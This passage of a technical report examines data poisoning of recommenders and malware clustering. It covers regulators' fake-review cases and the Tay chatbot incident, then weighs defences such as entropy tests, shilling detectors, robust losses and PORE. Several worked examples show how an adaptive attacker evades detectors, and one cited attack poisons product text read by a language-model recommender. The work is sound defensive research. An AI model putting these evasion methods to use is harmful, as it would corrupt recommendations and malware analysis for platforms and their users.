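| FTC, Digital Forensics | Lawsuit, October 2026 | Employees and paid outsiders posted fake positive reviews |
| FTC, GovAssist | Lawsuit, October 2026 | The company presented fabricated reviews on another site as genuine |
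| CMA, Dignity | Opened March 2026 | The company asked staff to write positive reviews |
| CMA, Pasta Evangelists | Opened March 2026 | Customers got undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |
| CMA, Just Eat | Opened March 2026 | The rating system inflated some star ratings |
| CMA, Autotrader and Feefo | Opened March 2026 | One-star reviews were missing from the site and its ratings |

All of these are accusations or open inquiries, not findings. Mondaq's *FTC Issues First Wave Of Warning Letters Under New Consumer Review Rule* calls the letters the FTC's first public enforcement step under the rule. Details of the two lawsuits come from Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026). In the Digital Forensics case, the FTC alleges that the paid reviewers included rideshare drivers, who photographed the company's paperwork in different places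 to suggest it had worked there. In October, Cochrane (2026) wrote on behalf of the UK's CMA in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five investigations were continuing.

The Just Eat, Autotrader and Feefo inquiries concern how companies handled ratings, not whether outsiders supplied false ones. Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* also reports that the CMA checked more than 100 businesses' websites in July 2025 and found that over half could be failing to comply with the law. Because this figure counts businesses, it can't be used to estimate the share of reviews that are fake.

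### A misled reader or a changed model?

A fake review can do harm without any machine learning. Suppose a restaurant has 20 genuine ratings with an average of 3.5 stars, and the owner buys ten five-star ratings. The average rises to 4.0, and everyone who views the page sees the inflated figure. Consumer law covers this deception, so a regulator can win its case without examining how a recommender used the ratings.

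The same ten ratings might also change which users the site recommends the restaurant to, but the higher average doesn't show by how much. To measure that effect, the operator would have to train the recommender once with the fake ratings and once without, then compare the recommendations that genuine users get. The hit ratios in the Yelp experiments are based on this comparison. A count of fake reviews or streams is closer to an attack fraction than to a measure of damage.

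A rise in sales after a campaign of fake reviews would leave the cause unclear. The campaign could have persuaded readers directly, raised the item's position in a list sorted by average rating, or changed a learned model. Real buyers would then add genuine ratings to the data, making the effects harder to separate.

### Do real attackers calculate their attacks?

Neither Smith's method nor the bought reviews required solving an optimisation problem, and nor did another poisoning incident in ATLAS. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan flooded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations, with abusive messages. Tay began producing similar messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its launch.

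Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry drew attention to this gap in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real-world attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons for this in network security: an outsider can't see a deployed model's gradients, the system isn't designed to answer an outsider's queries, and the features constrain one another, so the attacker can't change them freely.

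That discussion is about evasion and applies only in part to poisoning. An analyst who clusters malware in private also answers no queries, but the bridge attack on single-linkage clustering doesn't use gradients. A recommender gives recommendations to every account that asks, and PoisonRec needs only those responses to learn. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests, also for evasion, that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. The lack of gradients may therefore slow an attack without preventing it.

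A better explanation for why optimised attacks on recommenders are rare may be that simple ones work well enough. On Yelp data, an attack close to simple shilling produced most of the increase in hit ratio that Fang and colleagues got from their optimised attack. Most fraudsters would probably rather buy a few more accounts than pay someone to calculate influence functions. They would have more reason to optimise if platforms became good at removing fake accounts, because each remaining account would need to have a larger effect on recommendations.

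#### Exposure and frequency

Researchers who run worst-case tests can accept all of this, because their tests measure how exposed a system is, not how often it is attacked. The 2014 result on Malheur would stand even if nobody tried the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It describes new attacks that broke seven of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference.

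This reply justifies running the tests, but not any particular level of spending in response to the results. A company with a limited budget needs to know which attacks are likely, and its exposure to an attacker with perfect knowledge can be a poor guide to that. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model for neural networks applied to real deployments. For a platform that already faces thousands of bought reviews, stopping simple attacks will usually come first.

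### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders can see a suspicious review, but they can't tell which accounts a platform removed before training, or how its recommender would have behaved without the fake data. Platforms have little reason to publish these details, which could help attackers and embarrass the company. In malware clustering, the files may be public while the security company keeps its clusters private.

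Victims may not recognise an attack. Under single-linkage clustering, genuine stray samples can merge separate clusters, so a merge caused by an attacker may just look like poor clustering. Reuters reported a similar difficulty with antivirus software. Because the software produces false alarms for many reasons, security executives found it hard to assess how much damage the doctored files had done.

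The attacks that are discovered are also likely to be the careless ones. McAfee noticed the mutant ransomware because of its volume, and the identical compile times then exposed it. The few dozen samples that merged most of Malheur's clusters in the 2014 experiment would not have caused a noticeable rise in reports. Optimisation may also leave no trace in the fake profiles themselves. Fang and colleagues' profiles look so much like ordinary shilling that an investigator would have trouble telling the two apart without the attacker's code or messages.

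The absence of a confirmed optimised attack is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they happen, and that outsiders would have a 10% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing should lower the 50% only to about 47%. If outsiders had a 90% chance of hearing about it, hearing nothing should lower the 50% to about 9%. The 47% is not evidence that optimised attacks are common, because it comes almost entirely from the initial guess.

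## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

An attacker who knows how a defence works can often design an attack that gets around it, called an adaptive attack. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) expect a "cat-and-mouse game" in recommender security, where each new defence stops the known attacks until someone adapts. An operator can defend a system when data arrives, before training, during training, or after seeing the output. Some defences try to recognise poison, and attackers have found these easier to adapt to than defences that limit how much a few samples can change.

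### Testing samples before admitting them

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems* (Guralnik, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing each new file before adding it to a malware database. The test is for single-linkage clustering and measures how much the file would change the tree of clusters.

The measure is an entropy. Take the distance between two samples to be the height at which they merge, and consider every way of joining all n samples with n − 1 links and no loops. Some of these networks tie for the shortest total length. The entropy is

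DH = (1/n) × ln(number of networks ÷ number that tie for shortest).

If all the samples merge at the same height, every network ties and DH is 0. The six programs from the bridge example, at 0, 0.9, 2, 5, 6.1 and 7, have 1,296 possible networks. Of these, 36 tie, so DH is ln(36)/6, or about 0.60.

The test compares the entropy of the existing samples before and after the new one arrives. It first sets all distances at or below a chosen height to zero, so that it ignores small changes low in the tree. The bridge point at 3.4 lowers the height at which the two clusters merge from 3 to 1.6. If the chosen height is 2.2, the entropy falls from 0.46 to 0, and the database rejects the file.

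The choice of height matters because the entropy depends only on the tree's shape. At a height of 1.5, the two clusters are still the last to merge, so the entropy doesn't change and the bridge gets in. Guralnik and colleagues ran detectors at a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the tree's height, which here means 1.5 and below. By their definition, all four would miss this bridge. (The shortened formula they derive for the change leaves out a term and would flag it, so their simulations may have been more sensitive than the definition implies.)

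Guralnik and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets, one with 60 points in banana shapes and one with 51 points in clear nested clusters. Each run started with 75% of the data. The rest arrived one point at a time, and each arrival had a 25% or 50% chance of being a bridge point instead of a genuine one, so bridge points made up about 6% or 12% of the final data on average. The detectors worked very well on the nested clusters and less well on the bananas. The researchers also counted it as a success when a detector ignored a bridge that was too low for it to notice, which makes the results look better. They call the work "very preliminary", and their attacker did not adapt to the test.

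An adaptive attacker could submit the bridge before the second family arrives. Suppose the cut distance is 2.2 and the database holds only the programs at 0, 0.9 and 2 when the attacker submits the one at 3.4. It joins their cluster without changing how they are grouped. When the first program of a new family arrives at 5, it attaches to the program at 3.4, and the rest of its family joins the same cluster. The two families end up in one cluster, but the entropy test never raises an alarm because no existing clusters merge.

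An operator can also limit how many samples each sender may contribute. In the 2014 attack on Malheur, about 32 injected samples reduced 40 clusters to five. With a limit of five samples per sender, the attacker would need seven accounts. Knowing the limit doesn't make these accounts cheaper, but they may already be cheap. The limit also blocks most samples from honest senders that have thousands, such as antivirus companies.

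### Looking for fake profiles

Ratings can give a fake profile away because it usually disagrees with other people about the target. One common statistic averages this disagreement over the k items that a user has rated:

score = (1/k) Σ |r_j − m_j| / n_j,

where r_j is the user's rating of item j, m_j is the item's mean rating and n_j is its number of ratings. Dividing by n_j gives more weight to obscure items, which are easier to manipulate.

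Suppose a fake user gives 5 stars to a target film with 20 ratings and a mean of 3, and rates 20 popular films, each with 1,000 ratings, half a star from their means. The fake user's score is about 0.005, and the attacker can almost halve it by giving the target 4 stars instead. A genuine user who rates the popular films the same way, but gives 5 stars to an obscure film with four ratings and a mean of 3, scores about 0.024, more than four times the fake user's 0.005.

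Other detectors look for groups of users who behave alike. In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta (2007) said that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data, and proposed simpler methods that don't need labelled examples. Researchers usually have to simulate the fake profiles in labelled examples, and these may not resemble real attacks. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, Mehta and Nejdl's later PCA-VarSelect (2009) finds fake profiles from the covariance between users.

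*Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) describes a simple version of the PCA approach. For each user, the detector counts the other users whose correlation with that user exceeds a threshold, and flags the user if the count is too high. If the correlation threshold is low, the detector also flags genuine users. If the detector allows 30 close matches, it will catch an attacker with 58 similar accounts, because each account matches the other 57. An attacker who knows the limit can avoid detection by splitting the accounts into two groups of 29 and giving each group different filler items.

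At RecSys 2009, Cheng and Hurley presented an effective attack that avoids PCA detection, using fake profiles that have little in common with one another. At the same conference, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang reported that a carefully designed statistical detector could still catch such attacks. They left open whether an effective fake profile can be statistically identical to a genuine one. The fake profiles in the 2016 imitation attack on matrix factorisation passed only one weak test of their similarity to genuine profiles.

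*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) compared three detectors on several kinds of fake profile. On data from the review site Ciao, the PCA detector found hardly any fake users, whatever the attack or the number of fake profiles. Detectors trained on labelled examples generally did better, but one failed on data from the Chinese site Douban when the injection ratio was 1%. Even traditional shilling profiles could escape detection when there were few of them. Except for PCA on Ciao, the detectors exposed the fake users as their number grew, so they may at least limit the size of an attack.

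### How many false alarms can an operator afford?

Suppose a malware service receives 100,000 files in a day, 20 of which an attacker has injected. A detector catches 90% of injected files and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It therefore flags 18 injected files and about 1,000 genuine ones, so 1.8% of its alarms are correct. If an analyst needs an hour to check each file, the day's alarms will take over 1,000 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.018% of genuine files.

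The service could discard everything flagged without checking it and would lose only 1% of its genuine files. But some kinds of file would be discarded more often than others. The first samples of a new malware family are unlike anything in the database and may lie between known families, as bridge points do. If 40 files from a new family arrive that day and the detector flags half of them, the service loses 20 of the files it most needs to examine, although its overall false-alarm rate is still 1%.

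A detector's alarms may be correct more often in recommenders, because attackers often need a larger share of the accounts. The Yelp experiment with 0.5% fake users had 58 fake accounts and 11,534 genuine ones. The same detector would catch about 52 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 115 customers, so nearly a third of its alarms would be correct. If the site deletes all the flagged accounts, people with unusual tastes will probably suffer most, and obscure items may lose some of their few genuine ratings. The remaining fake accounts could then have more influence on those items.

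### Clustering methods that tolerate bad samples

An analyst can use an algorithm that ignores some of the data instead of searching for injected samples. Trimmed k-means leaves out a fixed number of the worst-fitting samples and clusters the rest. In the earlier example, an attacker made k-means merge the six genuine programs by adding a program at 15. Trimmed k-means, set to leave out one program, omits the injected one and recovers the original clusters, with a total squared distance of 4.0.

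An attacker who knows that the algorithm leaves out only one program can add two programs at 15. The best solution, with a total of 27.8, is then to leave out a genuine program, give the two injected ones their own cluster and put the other five genuine programs together. The analyst must therefore trim at least as many samples as the attacker adds. Even without an attack, trimming still removes a sample, which could be the only member of a new family.

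Trimming comes from statistical work on outliers. The table shows how the evidence for other approaches to robust clustering differs.

| Approach | Evidence | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy test | Simulated bridge attack, mostly caught on nested clusters | Yes in principle, but not tested |
| Density-based clustering (HDBSCAN\*) | Poisoning experiments, with heavy damage | Yes, the attacker knew the algorithm |
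| Combining several clusterings | Poisoning experiments, with some damage | Yes, by querying the algorithm |
| Counting shared neighbours | Mathematical guarantee for a limited share of bad points | Yes, within the theorem's conditions |
| Tolerating noise that forms no large cluster | Mathematical guarantee | Yes, by breaking that condition |

Cinà and colleagues found that ensembles of clusterings were also sensitive to their altered samples. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues suggested modelling clustering as a game between the algorithm and the attacker, but did not offer a secure algorithm. *A Grid Based Adversarial Clustering Algorithm* (2018) presents an algorithm designed with an adversary in mind. It describes clustering against an adversary as much harder than classification, and less studied.

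### Limiting the pull of each rating

Matrix factorisation normally squares each prediction error, so a rating far from the prediction pulls hard on the film's vector. A robust loss limits this pull. The table shows the effect of one on the earlier one-film example, where genuine users rate the film −1 and two fake users with u = 2 rate it +1. This loss caps each rating's pull at what it would be with an error of 0.5.

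| Genuine raters | Fake raters | v, ordinary loss | v, limited pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 2 | none | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.18 | +0.33 |

The robust loss removes most of the damage to the film with eight genuine raters but makes the attack on the film with two more effective. The fake users have more influence on that film's vector, so the algorithm treats the genuine ratings as outliers and limits their effect. Trimming, which drops the ratings that fit worst, carries the same risk. An attacker who knows about the defence would choose a film with few genuine ratings.

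Another approach, adversarial training, repeatedly makes small changes to the system's inputs or vectors that would increase its errors, and trains the system to perform well despite them. These changes don't necessarily resemble a new group of fake users who all rate the same item. Jia and colleagues say that several researchers have extended adversarial training to recommenders, but that neither this work nor the other robust training methods they reviewed proves a limit on the damage.

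A defence also has to cover the kind of data the attacker changes. *VENOMREC* (2026) attacks recommenders that use a language model to read product text and images. The table shows the share of top-20 lists that contained the promoted item on clothing data, with and without a few examples in the model's prompt.

| Defence | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 73.2% |
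| Filter for unusual user histories | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| Normalising the wording | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| Checking for rare words | 68.2% | 63.6% |

The filter for user histories barely helped, because it doesn't clean the product descriptions that the attacker altered. Even the best defence left the item in well over half of the lists. *VENOMREC* adapted these defences from other settings, so ones designed for this attack might do better. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) also tests its attack on recommenders with existing defences. Both papers propose a new attack, so neither is an independent test of the defences.

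### What does PORE guarantee?

PORE (2023) gives a mathematical guarantee against attackers who know everything about the recommender, including all the genuine ratings. It calls a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the N items recommended to that user stay in the list when an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings the fake users give. The operator can compute r separately for each user.

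The method works as follows:

1. Pick s users at random and train an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times with new random samples.
3. Let each recommender vote for one or more items for every user in its sample.
4. Give each user the N items with the most votes.

A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose samples include that user. Jia and colleagues tested PORE on the MovieLens dataset with 943 users. Their default settings were 200 users per sample, one vote per recommender and ten recommendations per user. Their theorem implies an upper limit on what PORE could guarantee a user under these settings. This limit assumes that the unaffected recommenders concentrate their votes on as few items as needed, so the real guarantees will usually be weaker.

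| Fake users | Share of Alice's samples without a fake user | Most of her ten items PORE can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 |
| 5 | 31% | 3 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1 |
| 11 | 7.5% | 0 |

With ten fake users, the attacker can influence about 90.5% of the votes for Alice. To push every genuine item out of her top ten, the attacker must split these votes among ten other items, giving each about 9.1%. One genuine item can still stay in her top ten if all the unaffected recommenders recommend it, because it then gets 9.5%. With eleven fake users, it gets at most 7.5%, and the guarantee no longer holds. PORE therefore guarantees nothing on this dataset, at these settings, above an attack fraction of about 1%. It may still work against larger attacks, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

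Jia and colleagues also adapted an earlier guarantee for classifiers to recommenders, but PORE did substantially better. On a MovieLens dataset with ten million ratings, the adapted method gave no guarantee against even a single fake user.

PORE loses little accuracy on clean data. On the 943-user dataset with item-based recommenders, 33.3% of the films it recommended were ones that users had rated in held-out data, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On a dataset of 6,040 users, the share was 26.3% with PORE and 27.0% with a single recommender. These figures come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the defaults of 200 and 500. With 300 users per sample, the limit on the smaller dataset drops from ten fake users to six. PORE also takes far more computation than a single recommender, since the main experiments trained 100,000 recommenders.

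The guarantee does not cover promotion attacks. If PORE guarantees eight of Alice's ten items, an attacker may still be able to put an item in one of the other two places, and do the same for every other user. Jia and colleagues leave guarantees against this to future work. The calculation also needs clean ratings, so an operator can't use it to certify data that may already contain fake profiles. Finally, the votes are estimated from random samples, so the guarantee could be wrong for at least one user, though the chance of this is at most 0.1%.

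### Keeping some label requests random

Active learners can limit an attacker's influence with less effort. Miller and colleagues, whose 2017 attack placed unlabelled points exactly on the learner's boundary, tested a mixed strategy. With probability p, the learner picks either a random example or the one expected to improve the learner most. Otherwise, it picks the example whose predicted label is least certain.

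On handwritten 5s and 6s, the learner did better under attack as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and at 0.75 its error fell quickly and steadily. Without an attack, all the mixtures performed about equally well. Always picking the example with the highest expected improvement worked well at first but led to a worse final boundary, because the learner chose too many examples from one class. Always picking at random resisted the attack but learned less well when there was no attack.

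The random version gives some protection even if the attacker knows p. In the earlier spam example, 20 injected messages out of 10,000 took all ten label requests. If the filter makes each choice at random with probability 0.75, the attacker can expect to take at most about 2.5. The attacker can't predict which choices will be random, and can't influence those by making the messages look more uncertain. Picking by expected improvement gives no such limit. Miller and colleagues' attacker injected points with low expected improvement, so that attack was poorly suited to defeating this strategy. An adaptive attacker might find points that look useful to the learner but aren't.

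### Checking what the system has learned

An analyst can check a clustering by repeating it on random halves of the data. A single point that bridges two clusters will be missing from about half of these runs, and in those runs the clusters will separate. An attacker who knows about this check can add seven near-copies of the point, so that at least one is present in 99% of the runs. This takes seven times as many samples, however large the dataset is. Halving the data also thins out genuine clusters, so small ones may look unstable without any attack. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues suggested that results on the stability of clusterings might help limit the effect of a single attack point, but did not develop the idea.

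Learners that use labels can be tested on data the attacker doesn't know. The active learner designed by Lin and two co-authors keeps a secret test set. If accuracy on that set drops after a new batch of labels, three people relabel the batch, and the learner discards any example on which they disagree. If each person labels 94% of genuine images correctly, as people did on CIFAR-10 in a study Lin's paper cites, all three will be right about 83% of the time, so the learner will discard roughly one genuine image in six.

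Lin and colleagues tested the learner on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, with human labellers who made mistakes 5% of the time. Without an attack, it needed 572 labels on average to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 1,186 for random selection. For the poisoning test, they prepared 67 images that fooled the ordinary learner but were not designed to get past the new defence.

A defence that relabels data when accuracy drops would miss the backdoor that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues planted, because the backdoor did not reduce accuracy on normal images. Relabelling would not help anyway, because the labels were already correct.

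In semi-supervised learning, a defender can look for chains of examples that acquire the same label one after another, as Carlini's monitoring defence does. An attacker who knows this might try to disguise the order by running several chains at once or linking them to genuine images. Genuine data can also form chains, such as photographs of the same bird from gradually changing angles, so discarding every chain would remove some of the similarities that semi-supervised learning relies on.

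### Undoing the damage

If an operator finds all the injected samples, the most reliable remedy is to delete them and retrain. Single-linkage produces the same tree from the same data, so clustering the genuine files again at the same cut distance restores the original clusters exactly. The operator must also replace anything the system saved during the attack, such as Malheur's prototypes.

Finding only some of the injected samples may not help. If each of three bridge points connects two clusters on its own, deleting two of them leaves the clusters merged. Recommenders recover more gradually as fake ratings are removed. In the example with eight genuine raters and two fake ones under the ordinary loss, deleting one fake rating moves the film's value from −0.24 to −0.46, which undoes about a third of the damage.

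Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen data without retraining the whole system. The influence functions that Fang and colleagues used to choose users can also estimate how a model would change if the operator deleted some ratings. This is quick, but the estimate assumes a small change, so it becomes less reliable as more ratings are deleted. A more exact method is to divide the users into separate groups and train a model on each. With 100 groups, deleting ten fake users means retraining at most ten models. PORE's samples overlap, and at the default settings about 91% of them would contain at least one of ten fake users, so most of its models would need retraining.

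Deleting the fake users also leaves behind any genuine ratings that the attack caused. In the Yelp experiment, 58 fake accounts put the target item into about 2,600 people's recommendations. If 5% of those people tried the item and rated it, there would be 130 new ratings from real customers, more than twice the number of fake ones. Many of these honest ratings would not exist without the attack, but the retrained recommender would still learn from them.
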